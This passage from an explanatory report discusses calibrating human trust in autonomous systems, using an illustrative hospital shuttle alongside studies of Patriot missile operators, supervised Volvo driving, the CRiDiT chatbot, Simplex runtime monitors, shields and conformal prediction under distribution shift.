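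A person can also get good results from a system that sometimes fails, as long as she knows when. Suppose the shuttle misjudges 1 crossing in 1,000 by day and 1 in 50 at dusk, while an operator who drives it remotely misjudges 1 in 200 at any hour. The table gives the errors in 9,000 daytime crossings and 1,000 at dusk. All numbers about the shuttle are again illustrative.

| Who drives | Errors by day | Errors at dusk | Total |
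|---|---|---|---|
| Shuttle always | 9 | 20 | 29 |
| Operator always | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Shuttle by day, operator at dusk | 9 | 5 | 14 |

The operator makes more errors than the shuttle overall, 50 against 29, but she halves the errors by taking over at dusk. If she knew only the totals, she would never take over.

The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) describes a driverless vehicle that drives itself on clear roads. When it detects a construction crew, it pulls over and signals a remote operator, who steers it past the roadworks. Engineers say a human is "in the loop" when she must approve each action, "on the loop" when she watches and intervenes if necessary, and "out of the loop" when the system acts without oversight. One vehicle may switch between all three during a trip.

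Operators can do harm if nobody has taught them when the system fails. *Developing AI Trust* (Razin and Alexander, 2024) describes how the Patriot air-defence system intercepted all nine ballistic missiles it engaged in the 2003 Iraq war, but also shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18C, killing three people. Before the war, testers had tried the system on a few intercepts of aircraft, tens of passes by live aircraft and hundreds of simulated flights. During the war, friendly aircraft flew tens of thousands of sorties, many with features absent from the tests. Razin and Alexander say that the operators had the time and the ability to see that these tracks weren't missiles, but they had been trained to trust the system.

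The Department of Defense guidebook gives a less hopeful view of missile defence. It warns that the time to respond may be too short for human judgement, and that operators may trust the system blindly or refuse to trust it at all. On the shuttle, too, the case for letting the operator decide depends heavily on how much time she has. It is much stronger for the fire drill, which she may hear about ten minutes ahead, than for a pedestrian who steps off the kerb 18 metres away and leaves her about two seconds.

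### How to read a confidence report

Suppose the operator's screen shows "path clear: 0.97". To use the number, she needs to know whether it describes one camera frame or the safety of the whole shuttle over the next few seconds.

She also needs to know the conditions in which engineers checked it. If all their recordings come from dry afternoons, nobody knows what 0.97 means on a wet evening. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, list useful questions about an AI system's output. They recommend comparing accuracy across groups of cases, and between the test data and the expected conditions of use. They also ask whether performance declines gradually or suddenly near the edge of the design domain.

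The best guide to how the system will perform on a wet evening is its record on other wet evenings. Suppose that on 60 such occasions the screen showed a confidence of at least 0.95 that the path was clear, and the path was clear on 51 of them. That is 85%, well below the stated confidence. With only 60 cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 74% to 92%, but even the top of that range is below 95%.

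What she should do then depends on the cost of a mistake. Let p be the probability that the path is clear, L the cost of driving on when it isn't, and c the cost of slowing down needlessly. Slowing down is the better choice when

(1 − p) × L > p × c

If L is 100 times c, she should slow the shuttle whenever p is below 100/101, or about 0.99. A confidence of 0.97 is therefore too low, even if it is perfectly calibrated. If the object on the road were either a paper bag or a small stone, L might be only twice c, and any confidence above about 0.67 would be enough to drive on.

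No operator can work this out while the shuttle is moving at 8 m/s. The engineers have to do it in advance and give her a rule, such as "on wet evenings, limit the speed to 5 m/s whatever the screen shows".

A display can be bad even when the number behind it is sound. Larwood and colleagues give the example of a light that is green above 50% and red below, and so flickers when the value hovers around 50%. The usual remedy is to set two limits. The shuttle's light might turn amber below 0.90 and go back to green only above 0.95.

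They also work through the example of a hypothetical assistant that recommends a landing order to air traffic controllers. If the recommendation keeps changing, or takes too long to understand, some controllers may stop looking at it and others may accept it without understanding it. The same display fault can therefore cause both disuse and misuse. The example is a design exercise, and experiments are needed to find out how real operators respond to displayed confidence.

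### When 55 warnings in 56 are false

A monitor can classify most stretches of road correctly and still be wrong in nearly all its warnings. Suppose the shuttle can't handle 1 stretch in 1,000, perhaps because of low sun or an odd shadow, and a monitor flags 90% of those stretches and 5% of the rest. Over 100,000 stretches, it would flag 90 correctly and 4,995 incorrectly, so about 98% of its warnings would be false alarms.

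| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stretch defeats the shuttle | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Stretch is fine | 4,995 | 94,905 | 99,900 |
| Total | 5,085 | 94,915 | 100,000 |

Only 90 of the 5,085 flags are real, which is 1.8%, or about 1 in 56. Bayes' rule gives the same answer:

P(defeat | flag) = (0.90 × 0.001) / (0.90 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.999) ≈ 0.018

False flags outnumber real ones because the monitor has many more ordinary stretches to misjudge. A flag is still informative because it raises the chance of trouble 18-fold. Without a flag, the chance falls to about 1 in 9,500.

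If the operator supervises six shuttles that each cover 400 stretches in a shift, she gets about 122 flags, of which two are real. There is an even chance that the first 39 flags she sees will all be false. Liebherr and colleagues cite evidence that false alarms reduce trust more than misses do, so she may well, understandably, start to dismiss the flags, including the real ones.

Raising the monitor's threshold reduces false flags but makes the monitor miss more dangerous stretches. A stricter setting might flag 60% of the dangerous stretches and 0.5% of the rest. About 1 flag in 9 would then be real, but the monitor would miss 40 of every 100 dangerous stretches instead of 10. To catch 90% of them and have half the flags be real, the engineers would need to cut the false-flag rate from 5% to 0.09%, which they can't do without a better monitor.

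The right threshold therefore depends on what a flag triggers. If a flag makes the shuttle slow from 8 to 5 m/s for a 50-metre stretch, each false flag delays it by less than four seconds. The 55 false flags for each real warning add up to about three and a half minutes, which the hospital may accept. If every flag interrupts the operator, the same threshold is unworkable. The engineers could use a low threshold to slow the shuttle and a high one to call the operator.

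Training can easily give operators the wrong idea of how often flags are real. To save time, an instructor might make 1 stretch in 10 dangerous in the simulator. With the same monitor, two flags in three are then real, and the trainee starts work expecting that rate when the true rate is 1 in 56. She needs to hear the true rate and practise with long runs of false flags. She should also learn that the rate changes with the conditions. If snow makes 1 stretch in 20 dangerous and the monitor still works as well as before, almost half its flags are real, so an operator who knows that it has started to snow can take the same flag far more seriously.

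### Measuring trust

Engineers need to measure the operator's trust to find out whether training has worked, and most researchers use questionnaires. Razin and Alexander count more than 60 trust surveys for automation, robots and computers, and say they vary widely in proven reliability and validity. Some produce a single score for how much a person trusts the system. Others measure belief in the system's competence separately from belief that it will follow the rules and serve the person's goals. A shuttle operator might trust the detector but doubt that its manufacturer reports faults, and a single score would hide the difference. Short surveys suit repeated use during a task and long ones suit the time before and after it, but too many questions tire people and make their answers less reliable.

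A survey captures only what an operator is aware of, so Razin and Alexander recommend combining it with measures of behaviour and bodily signals. Researchers can count how often the operator accepts or overrides the system, or use an eye tracker to record how long she watches it. The results may conflict, as in this invented example for one operator.

| Measure | Result | Possible cause other than trust |
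|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | 3 out of 7, fairly low trust | A bad incident that morning |
| Reliance | She overrode the shuttle on 1 trip in 200 | Five other shuttles needed her attention |
| Gaze | She watched its video 10% of the time | Boredom, or more urgent screens |
| Heart rate | It rose at busy crossings | Stress of any kind |

The questionnaire suggests distrust, while the override count and her gaze suggest high trust. The measures differ because the first records an attitude, the second an action and the third where she is looking. Razin and Alexander cite experiments in which people in simulated emergencies followed robots they had seen make dangerous mistakes. Ding and colleagues avoid heart rate because it reflects stress but not necessarily trust.

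Such a conflict can help identify the remedy. Low stated trust combined with almost total reliance suggests that the operator is overloaded and needs fewer shuttles. If her stated trust were also high, she might need to see more examples of the system's failures.

The setting in which trust is measured also matters. The US defence department set up the Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation (CaTE) in 2023. *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems*, by Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues, describes the US Army's part of the programme, which collected trust measures from more than 80 soldiers in table-top exercises, mock combat and simulations. After a live exercise, the team built a virtual version with the same terrain, controllers and systems, which lets researchers repeat conditions that occur only once in the field.

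### Estimating trust during operation

An operator can't fill in a questionnaire every minute. Williams, Chapman and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions*, built a model that predicts her trust from how well the system has been performing. Its simplest version updates trust T at each time step k:

T[k+1] = A × T[k] + B × P[k] + G

P is the system's recent performance compared with its longer-term record. A determines how much of the old trust persists, B how strongly performance changes trust, and G is a constant. The model uses one set of values when performance is worse than usual and another when it is better, because people may lose trust faster than they gain it.

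Suppose trust is 70 on a scale of 0 to 100, A is 0.9 and G is 7, so trust stays at 70 when performance P is zero. If B is 20 for bad performance and 5 for good, a P of −0.5 lowers trust to 60, but a P of +0.5 raises it only to 72.5. The operator's trust therefore takes several good periods to recover from one bad one.

To find realistic values, Williams and colleagues asked 51 people to supervise simulated robots that searched a 50-kilometre square for 30 survivors. Participants set how far the robots spread out. A wider formation searched faster but was worse at confirming survivors. Participants also did subtraction problems and reported each rise or fall in their trust in steps of five points. The simulation paused if someone reported nothing for 45 seconds. The researchers fitted the model to each person's first full session and tested it on the second.

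The participants fell into three groups. About 59% responded to good and bad performance in broadly similar ways, 33% lost trust faster than they gained it, and 8%, or about four people, did the opposite. A model for each group predicted trust better than one model for everybody. For the two smaller groups, the group models also had a lower maximum error than the individual models, which Williams and colleagues attribute to people behaving differently in their second session. This comparison may favor small groups, since the largest error among four people is usually smaller than the largest among 51.

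If the grouping holds up, a control room could assign a new operator to a group after a short trial and then estimate her trust with few further questions. But the model predicts the trust people report, so it has the weaknesses of self-reports. Some of its fitted values are also hard to interpret. In the group that lost trust quickly, B is negative in both modes, so a larger improvement in performance lowers the predicted trust. Even a correct trust estimate of 80 can't show whether the operator trusts the system too much, because that also depends on how trustworthy the system is.

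### CRiDiT, a closed loop in a chatbot

Closed-loop calibration acts on the gap between trust and trustworthiness. Ding and colleagues tried it in CRiDiT, a chatbot rather than a physical system. Fifteen people each used the chatbot in one session for hiring, financial or legal tasks, and the software logged 144 steps in total.

About 85% of the weight in the estimate of a user's trust, H, goes to whether she accepts the chatbot's answers, and the rest goes to her own ratings. The estimate of the system's trustworthiness, M, is belief plus half the uncertainty, the same sum that Herd and Heinemann use for traffic cones. It starts at 0.85 + 0.15/2 = 0.925.

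A hidden observer supplied the evidence that changed M. The observer sometimes secretly altered a prompt to make the chatbot's answer worse or to correct a fault. Before the user saw the answer, the observer also recorded how good or bad each intervention was. M therefore reflects a researcher's judgements and doesn't measure the quality of the output.

When the gap H − M is above the threshold, the software warns the user to check the answer and prompts the chatbot to explain its limits. When the gap is below the negative of that threshold, the software reports undertrust, reassures the user, and prompts the chatbot to correct any known flaw. The threshold was 0.06 for legal tasks, 0.07 for financial tasks and 0.08 for hiring.

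In one legal session, the user's trust (H) began at 0.658, the gap was −0.267, and the software reported undertrust. By the fifth step, H had risen to 0.876, while two faults introduced by the observer had lowered M to 0.492. The gap was then +0.384, and the software reported overtrust. At the next step, after seeing the faulty answer, the user lowered her trust to 0.650. Much of the reported overtrust therefore arose because M fell before she saw the answer, while H fell only afterwards.

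The testbed departed from its design in three ways.

- Because M started from a general benchmark score and initial trust averaged only 0.658, all 15 sessions began in "undertrust" before anyone had asked a question.
- The legal tasks had the strictest threshold because they carried the most risk, but they triggered the fewest interventions. The gap exceeded the threshold on 64% of legal steps, compared with 69% for hiring and 82% for financial tasks. Gaps on the legal tasks were simply smaller.
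- The design prescribed explanations for overtrust, but corrections closed the gap more reliably. Corrections narrowed it on all 6 occasions, while explanations that added background narrowed it on only 1 of 4.

The comparison between corrections and explanations is weaker evidence than it looks. A correction counts as good evidence about the chatbot, so it raises M and tends to close the gap even if the user becomes no more careful. In three of the six cases, the user's trust rose as well. A warning alone left trust unchanged on 21 of 26 overtrust steps, which is discouraging for designers who hope to calibrate trust with warning text. The observer also chose when to intervene, so it is impossible to tell from the logs what caused each change.

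Ding and colleagues conclude that the loop should compare the evidence behind the two estimates, because a gap between them doesn't show which is wrong. On the shuttle, a gap of 0.3 might mean that the operator is complacent or that a monitor is miscalibrated, and warning her would help only if she were complacent. The shuttle would also need automatic sources for both estimates, and it couldn't wait for her to rate its last decision.

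### What official guidance asks

The Software Engineering Institute, a US research centre that works on CaTE, published a guidebook on calibrated trust in April 2025. According to *CaTE guidebook publication details and scope* (2026), Mellinger, Brooks and colleagues wrote it for people who develop and test lethal autonomous weapons with machine-learning components. The guidebook covers the system's trustworthiness and its operators' trust.

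The Department of Defense guidebook of September 2025 applies to military autonomous systems more broadly. It says that testers can measure trustworthiness more objectively than trust, which varies with each person's experience and personality. Tests should establish when the system works, when it doesn't, and when its performance is uncertain. They should also establish whether everyone who deals with the system, from the operator to the maintenance crew, gets enough information to do their job. For the shuttle, that means telling the operator both the detector's average accuracy and that it performs poorly at dusk.

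The guidebook also says testers should examine the moments when control passes between the system and a person, including cases where the person should intervene but doesn't. It leaves differences between individual operators to education and training, and it says the department's measures of how people and autonomous systems work together are not yet mature.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. Providers must design these systems so that overseers can understand their limits, interpret and override their output, stop them, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. In July 2026 the EU postponed these duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Road vehicles come mainly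 under separate approval law, so Article 14 would affect the shuttle only indirectly.

### Whether trust is the right thing to test

Critics of this approach can draw on Tate's proposal to replace talk of trust with specific claims and evidence. They hold that testers should determine whether the system works and disregard how the operator feels about it, because trust can rise when the system hasn't improved. Razin and Alexander themselves report that merely appearing transparent can increase users' trust, and that vendors have an interest in increasing it as far as possible. A test that rewards high trust would encourage vendors to work on the display rather than on parts such as the brakes.

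Razin and Alexander agree that maximum trust is the wrong goal, but they reply that ignoring trust has serious consequences, as the Patriot shootdowns show. Testers who examined only the missile system would have missed that its operators had learned not to question it. Tate's own definition of trustworthiness supports Razin and Alexander, because it requires that people dependably use the system correctly, which testers can check only by watching people use it.

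The criticism does hold when a test uses a trust score as its final result. Suppose two operators each supervise 200 trips, and the shuttle needs help on 40 of them. The first operator takes over on 30 of those 40 trips and on 16 of the others. The second takes over on 10 of the 40 and on 36 of the others. Both take over 46 times, and both may rate their trust in the shuttle as 5 out of 7 on a questionnaire, but the second operator fails to take over on 30 trips when the shuttle needs help. Testers should therefore judge operators by whether they take over on the right trips. A questionnaire can then help explain the mistakes. The second operator may not know that the shuttle performs poorly at dusk, which training can correct, or she may know it but have too many other vehicles to watch.

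## The view that an automatic fallback should act instead of the operator

When a pedestrian steps off the kerb 18 metres ahead, even an alert operator may be too slow. If she takes one second to notice him and press the stop button, the shuttle travels 8 metres before it begins its usual 12-metre stop. It therefore needs 20 metres and hits him at 4 m/s. The shuttle's numbers are still illustrative.

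Some engineers therefore want a fallback that acts without the operator. If confidence in the shuttle's safety dropped too low, a second controller would take over and brake. This controller would be simple enough for engineers to verify in advance.

They can also point to evidence that people supervise automation badly. *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*, from the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, reports that drivers were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement after a month with Volvo's Pilot Assist as at the start. In the simulator study *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, drivers supervising automation reacted to hazards later, and with less time left before a collision, than when they drove manually.

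### Drivers who saw the obstacle and hit it

Getting people to watch the road doesn't fully solve the problem. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) asked 106 Volvo employees to supervise a car that drove itself behind another car round a Swedish test track at up to 70 km/h. After 30 minutes, the car in front swerved to reveal a stationary dummy car or a full rubbish bag about 60 metres, or three seconds, ahead.

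In the first experiment, 30 drivers got brief instructions and no reminders to pay attention. Eleven looked away for more than eight seconds at a time, and one was asleep when the obstacle appeared. The car braked by itself, so nobody crashed.

For the other 76 drivers, the car did not brake. They got reminders whenever they looked away for too long, and the researchers told them about the car's limitations beforehand. These drivers watched the road much better, but 21 of them (28%) still crashed with their eyes on the obstacle.

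| Preparation and reminders | Drivers who crashed |
|---|---|
| Written instructions, reminders to watch the road | 5 of 16 |
| Classroom training, reminders to watch the road | 7 of 30 |
| Classroom training, reminders to watch the road and hold the wheel | 9 of 30 |

The differences between the groups are small enough to be due to chance. Many of the drivers who crashed said they had expected the car to deal with the obstacle. Their trust that it would averaged 6.2 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.8 for the others. Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021), in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, timed the same drivers' reactions from video. Those who crashed generally reacted later at every stage, and some never touched the steering wheel.

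The drivers rated their trust after the event, so the crash may have affected their answers. They also knew they were on a test track with test leaders in the car, and some said hitting the obstacle probably wouldn't have been dangerous. No group drove manually, so the study doesn't show how many people would have hit the obstacle in an ordinary car.

A later result weakens the case against human operators. *The driver response process in assisted and automated driving* (Pipkorn, 2022) reports that no drivers crashed when an automated car asked them to take over before the same event. People can evidently take over if the car tells them clearly and early enough. Even so, the drivers looked at the road less than manual drivers did for up to 15 seconds after the request. The shuttle covers 120 metres in that time, so a request might work for roadworks that the shuttle detects from far away,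 but not for a pedestrian at the kerb.

De Winter, of Delft University of Technology, thinks people are probably inadequate supervisors of today's driving automation. In a simulator study with 91 participants, he and his colleagues tested the reverse arrangement, in which the person drives and the computer takes control only if an eye tracker shows that the driver is distracted. A driverless shuttle has nobody on board to drive it, so its backup has to be another controller.

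### The Simplex architecture

The standard design for such a backup is the Simplex architecture, which engineers first proposed for testing new controllers safely on critical systems. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) describes its three parts: a main controller that performs well but may fail, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that switches control between them. On the shuttle, the following steps might repeat ten times a second.

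1. The main controller, which here includes the learned detector and the planner, proposes a command such as "continue at 8 m/s".
2. The monitor works out where that command could take the shuttle before the next check.
3. It checks whether the safe controller could still stop the shuttle in time from there.
4. If so, the shuttle carries out the command. If not, the safe controller takes over and brakes.

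According to an article in Aerospace America, the monitor supports the claim that the system can stay within specified safety limits under stated assumptions. Engineers don't have to prove the broader claim that the main controller is correct. The monitor's check must finish before the system has to act, so a decision due in milliseconds allows a less thorough check than one due in seconds.

The monitor must switch while the safe controller can still recover. Suppose the shuttle approaches a stationary obstacle at distance d and speed v. Let a be its deceleration, t₁ the delay before the brakes take effect and t₂ the time between checks. The main controller may keep control until the next check only if

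d ≥ v × (t₁ + t₂) + v² / (2a)

At 8 m/s, with a deceleration of 4 m/s², a brake delay of 0.5 seconds and a check every 0.1 seconds, the right-hand side is 4.8 + 8 = 12.8 metres. If the monitor waits until the obstacle is 10 metres away, even a perfect safe controller can't prevent a collision.

If wet leaves halve the shuttle's deceleration under braking, the limit grows to 20.8 metres. A monitor that still assumed a dry road could let the shuttle come within 12.8 metres of an obstacle before braking, and the shuttle would hit it at more than 5 m/s. The engineers could always assume wet leaves, but then the safe controller would take over on dry days for obstacles that the planner could easily have handled.

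Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer try to avoid this choice in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026). Their monitor works out during operation which states the safe controller can recover from in the current context, and it can choose among several safe controllers. The better the engineers know these limits, the longer they can leave the main controller in charge. In tests on path tracking for mobile robots, the design maintained safety when the researchers deliberately introduced faults.

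A formula like the one above isn't always available. Nesti and colleagues could calculate the recoverable states for a motorised pendulum, but for a small rover they used simple limits on speed and distance to obstacles.

Proving in advance that the safe controller works may also be too hard, especially if the controller is a capable one. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that checks during operation can replace this proof. In one case study, the method prevented collisions in simulated groups of F-16 aircraft whose neural-network controllers occasionally gave unsafe commands.

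### How confident the shuttle must be to go on

The distance rule works when the obstacle's position is known. But a pedestrian at the kerb may or may not step out, so in that case the monitor needs a probability p that the shuttle can continue safely. It can get p from the assumptions of a proof or from predicted safety margins.

The comparison of costs that told the operator when to slow down also gives the value of p at which the shuttle should stop. Let C be the cost of a crash and S the cost of an unnecessary stop. If stopping always prevents the crash and a necessary stop costs nothing, going on is the better choice when

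p > C / (C + S)

If a crash costs 1,000 times as much as an unnecessary stop, the threshold is 1,000/1,001, or about 99.9%.

When confidence is this close to 100%, a small error in it can change whether the shuttle should stop. Suppose the monitor reports 99.95%, which means a 1 in 2,000 chance of a crash, but the true chance is 1 in 200. The shuttle continues, and the expected harm equals that of 5 unnecessary stops, whereas stopping would have done the harm of about one. The reported confidence is wrong by less than half a percentage point, which would barely change the expected calibration error. The error is also hard to detect in tests, because it takes about 3,000 trials without a failure to support a claim of 99.9%.

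A ratio of 1,000 is arguably too low, because it means the hospital would accept one crash to avoid 1,000 unnecessary stops. Few hospitals would agree to that if the crash were likely to injure someone. At a ratio of one million, the threshold rises to 99.9999%, and the hospital will probably never have enough data to check whether the monitor is calibrated at that level.

This is a good reason to base emergency stops on the distance rule wherever possible, because the rule depends on quantities engineers can measure, such as speed and grip. A probability threshold is easier to defend for milder responses. Zheng and colleagues also accept thresholds from testing as evidence for when to intervene, but warn that they are not formal safety guarantees.

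### Between carrying on and stopping

A milder response lets the shuttle react earlier and stop less often. Suppose that slowing to 5 m/s costs a tenth as much as an unnecessary stop and halves the expected cost of a crash. With a crash still costing 1,000 stops, the expected costs, in units of one stop, are

- carry on: 1,000 × (1 − p)
- slow down: 0.1 + 500 × (1 − p)
- stop: p

Carrying on has the lowest expected loss when p is above 99.98%, slowing down when p is between about 99.82% and 99.98%, and stopping when p is below that. At 99.85% confidence, the shuttle slows down, but it would have stopped if its only other choice were to carry on.

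The right response also depends on why confidence is low.

| Response | On the shuttle | Most useful when |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | Drop from 8 to 5 m/s, which cuts the stopping distance from 12 to 5.6 metres | Someone might step out |
| Widen margins | Leave 2 metres round each person instead of 1 | The shuttle is unsure where people are or where they will go |
| Gather more data | Creep forward to see past a parked van | Something blocks the view |
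| Ask the remote operator | Wait at the roadside while she looks | The object is unfamiliar but there is no rush |
| Stop | Brake in lane | Nothing milder is safe enough |

Feng describes a way to automatically widen a robot's safety margins around pedestrians. The software predicts where people will walk and uses adaptive conformal prediction to estimate how wrong the predictions may be. A shield (software that blocks unsafe actions) then rules out movements that are too risky given that uncertainty. The robot achieved higher safety rates and kept further from people than with the comparison methods. Journey times were similar in two settings but longer in a third, where the crowd was dense.

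A shield can leave the main controller in charge and block only some of its actions, such as pulling out to pass a parked van. Zheng and colleagues suggest tightening these restrictions as uncertainty grows and switching to the safe controller only when the restrictions are no longer enough.

*Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* (2019) instead mixes the commands of the two controllers in changing proportions, because sudden switches make performance uneven. With mixing, an indoor test vehicle left its track 60% less often than under the learned controller alone. But mixing can be dangerous near an obstacle, because if one controller steers left around it and the other steers right, the averaged command can send the vehicle straight into it.

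### Giving control back

After an emergency stop, something has to decide when the main controller may drive again. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) describes the traditional Simplex design as leaving the safe controller in control permanently. The paper's own version can return control to a neural controller and retrain it during operation, so that the neural controller becomes less likely to give unsafe commands. On the shuttle, retraining would change a component that the safety case describes, so evidence about the old version might no longer apply.

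If the safe controller gives back control too easily, the two controllers may alternate rapidly, which Nesti and colleagues warn can make the system unstable. Separate limits for taking control and giving it back would help. For example, the safe controller might take over when an obstacle is less than 12.8 metres away and give control back only after the next 20 metres have been clear for three seconds.

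A clear road doesn't show that a fault is gone, though. If the detector has missed several pedestrians because its lens is dirty, it will miss the next one too. *A Context-Aware Trust Management and Calibration Framework for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Khan and Fischmeister, 2026) requires the system to pass a test before it regains trust.

Their framework monitors a vehicle's behaviour against rules written in signal temporal logic and records the results as belief, disbelief and uncertainty. They call this record "trust", although it is a score for the vehicle and not a person's attitude. When the score falls, the framework sets a recovery task, called a Temporary Calibration Assignment. It uses model predictive control, a planning method that simulates possible actions a short way ahead, to design a task that is safe and achievable. The score recovers if the vehicle complies and falls further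 if it doesn't.

The shuttle's task might be to drive around an empty car park at 3 m/s and stop for a dummy. The counts in the table are invented, and the belief and disbelief values are calculated from them using the simple counting formulas in the traffic-cone example.

| Stage | Observations that support the claim | Observations against it | Belief | Disbelief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fault | 18 | 0 | 0.90 | 0 |
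| After five violations | 18 | 5 | 0.72 | 0.20 |
| After 25 good results in the task | 43 | 5 | 0.86 | 0.10 |
| Or after 25 bad results in the task | 18 | 30 | 0.36 | 0.60 |

In a traffic simulator, the framework correctly distinguished vehicles that complied with their task from those that did not. This is a useful check of the logic, but a real fault may come and go. The task also has to be safe, and making it safe may remove the conditions that caused the failure. If the shuttle missed pedestrians at dusk, 25 good results on a bright afternoon would raise its score even if no one had fixed the problem. Its engineers would have to repeat the test at dusk, with dummies.

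### When stopping is dangerous

Stopping is a poor fallback for an aircraft in flight, and even the shuttle shouldn't stop on a level crossing or across the ambulance entrance. In *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI*, Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2022) describe one kind of shield that may need to halt the system while the shield calculates. They recommend it only where halting does no harm.

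Engineers can sometimes avoid the problem by making the decision earlier. The shuttle could wait before a level crossing until there is room on the far side, so that it never needs to stop on the rails. An aircraft needs a different safe controller, perhaps one that flies it to a landing site.

Sometimes no option meets a fixed safety threshold. Suppose the shuttle is already on the crossing, and the chance of avoiding a crash is 98% if it drives on and 90% if it stops. A rule that blocks every action below 99.9% would block both. Könighofer and colleagues also describe shields with a relative threshold, which could compare the two options and let the shuttle drive on.

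Stopping too often may also be dangerous. The monitor from the operator's example flags about 5% of stretches of road, so a shuttle that stopped at every flag would make about 20 emergency stops in a shift. Only about one stop in 56 would be necessary. Passengers might fall, and a cyclist close behind might run into the shuttle.

Even so, the cost calculation favours these stops. If every stretch of road that the shuttle cannot handle would end in a crash, continuing after a flag carries a 1.8% chance of a crash, and its expected cost equals that of 18 unnecessary stops. Stopping would be worse only if it caused an equally costly crash more than about once in 60 times. The objection is therefore strong on a busy road with fast traffic behind, and much weaker on a quiet campus road where the shuttle can slow down gently.

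### What the monitor cannot detect

A monitor that relies on the detector's labels will repeat the detector's mistakes. Zheng and colleagues point out that a monitor can detect a violation only if the system gives it the relevant information.

Könighofer and colleagues note that unfamiliar inputs can produce predictions that vary very little, so checking the detector's uncertainty may not help. Nesti and colleagues run the neural network and the safety functions in separate software environments on the same computer. This protects the safe controller if the network's software is slow or is hacked, but it doesn't help if a sensor gives both environments the same wrong data.

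A blind spot shared by the main controller and its monitor can greatly increase the number of dangerous errors that go uncaught. Suppose the controller makes a dangerous error once in 10,000 stretches of operation, and the monitor catches 90% of dangerous situations in tests. If the two fail independently, the monitor misses one dangerous error per 100,000 stretches. If it uses the same camera as the controller and catches only 20% of the controller's actual dangerous errors, it misses eight per 100,000. Engineers should therefore test the monitor on the controller's own mistakes.

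They can also give the monitor a separate sensor and a simpler task. A laser scanner could measure the distance to anything solid in or moving towards the shuttle's path, and the safe controller could brake without waiting for software to classify it. In the Tempe crash, such a monitor could have acted while the software was still reclassifying Elaine Herzberg. It would also brake unnecessarily for some drifting plastic bags.

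## Do confidence estimates hold in unfamiliar conditions?

On a dry afternoon like the hundreds in its test records, the shuttle hardly needs a confidence estimate, because its engineers already know how often it fails. It needs one on the first snowy evening or during a fire drill. But the engineers calibrated the estimate on the dry afternoons, so its guarantee is weakest in the conditions where the planner, the operator and the fallback have most use for it. (The shuttle's numbers are still illustrative.)

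### How a closed loop breaks exchangeability

Conformal prediction sets its threshold from past errors. The proof of its guarantee assumes that the old examples and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. If someone shuffled tonight's frame in with the shuttle's 99 calibration frames, the errors should not help identify it. But if snow makes errors larger than they were during calibration, tonight's error will usually rank near the top, and the prediction set will miss the true label more often than promised.

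Frames from a moving vehicle aren't exchangeable even in good weather, because each one resembles the one before. *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (Lin, Dutta et al., 2025) avoids counting near-identical frames as separate examples by taking one random moment from each recorded run. Errors can still bunch together during operation. A 10% miss rate could mean that the shuttle loses each pedestrian in one frame out of ten, which the planner can smooth over, or that it misses one pedestrian in ten for the whole approach.

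The vehicle's own actions also change the data. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, note that records of people crossing in front of a slow car don't show what people do when the car accelerates. Suppose the shuttle's engineers calibrate at 5 m/s and find that 90% of pedestrians stay within 0.8 metres of their predicted paths. With that small radius, the planner lets the shuttle pass people at 8 m/s. Some of them now hesitate or jump back, and the 90% radius grows to 1.3 metres. If the engineers recalibrate, the planner slows the shuttle down, people walk normally again, and 1.3 metres is too wide. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) calls this an endogenous distribution shift, because the system's own controller causes it, even if outside conditions such as the weather stay the same.

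Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues handle the problem in rounds. The vehicle starts with a radius wide enough to be safe, drives, and records how people move. Before it adopts a new plan, the software adds the most that people's paths could change in response:

new radius = measured radius + β × (largest change in the vehicle's commands)

If changing the shuttle's acceleration by 1 m/s² moves a pedestrian's path by at most 0.5 metres, β is 0.5. A plan that changes the acceleration by 0.4 m/s² then needs a radius of 1.0 metre instead of 0.8. The guarantee still holds after the update, but only if the engineers know β, and people don't always respond in proportion. If the shuttle slows slightly, a waiting pedestrian may decide to cross, which moves her path by several metres. Each plan also runs to the end without reacting to what people do, whereas the shuttle has to react many times a second.

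Other methods recalibrate until the vehicle's behaviour and people's responses settle. This doesn't guarantee coverage after each change before then, as *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes.

### Detecting unfamiliar input

The shuttle could instead try to recognise when an input is unlike the calibration data, and slow down or ask for help. It might use the input's distance from the training examples, the disagreement between models in an ensemble, or a conformal p-value, which is the share of past examples at least as unusual as the new one. If conditions haven't changed, only about one input in 20 should have a p-value of 0.05 or less. A long run of low values therefore suggests a shift, and *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) recommends watching for such runs.

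Unfamiliar input isn't always dangerous. Lin and colleagues trained a small neural network to balance a pole on a moving cart, then changed the pole's mass, its length and the strength of gravity. Many of these changes produced movements very unlike those in training, yet the pole stayed up with a good margin. On average, the controller coped with a different mass but did worse under stronger gravity and at some pole lengths. A detector that halted the cart at every unfamiliar movement would often have done so unnecessarily.

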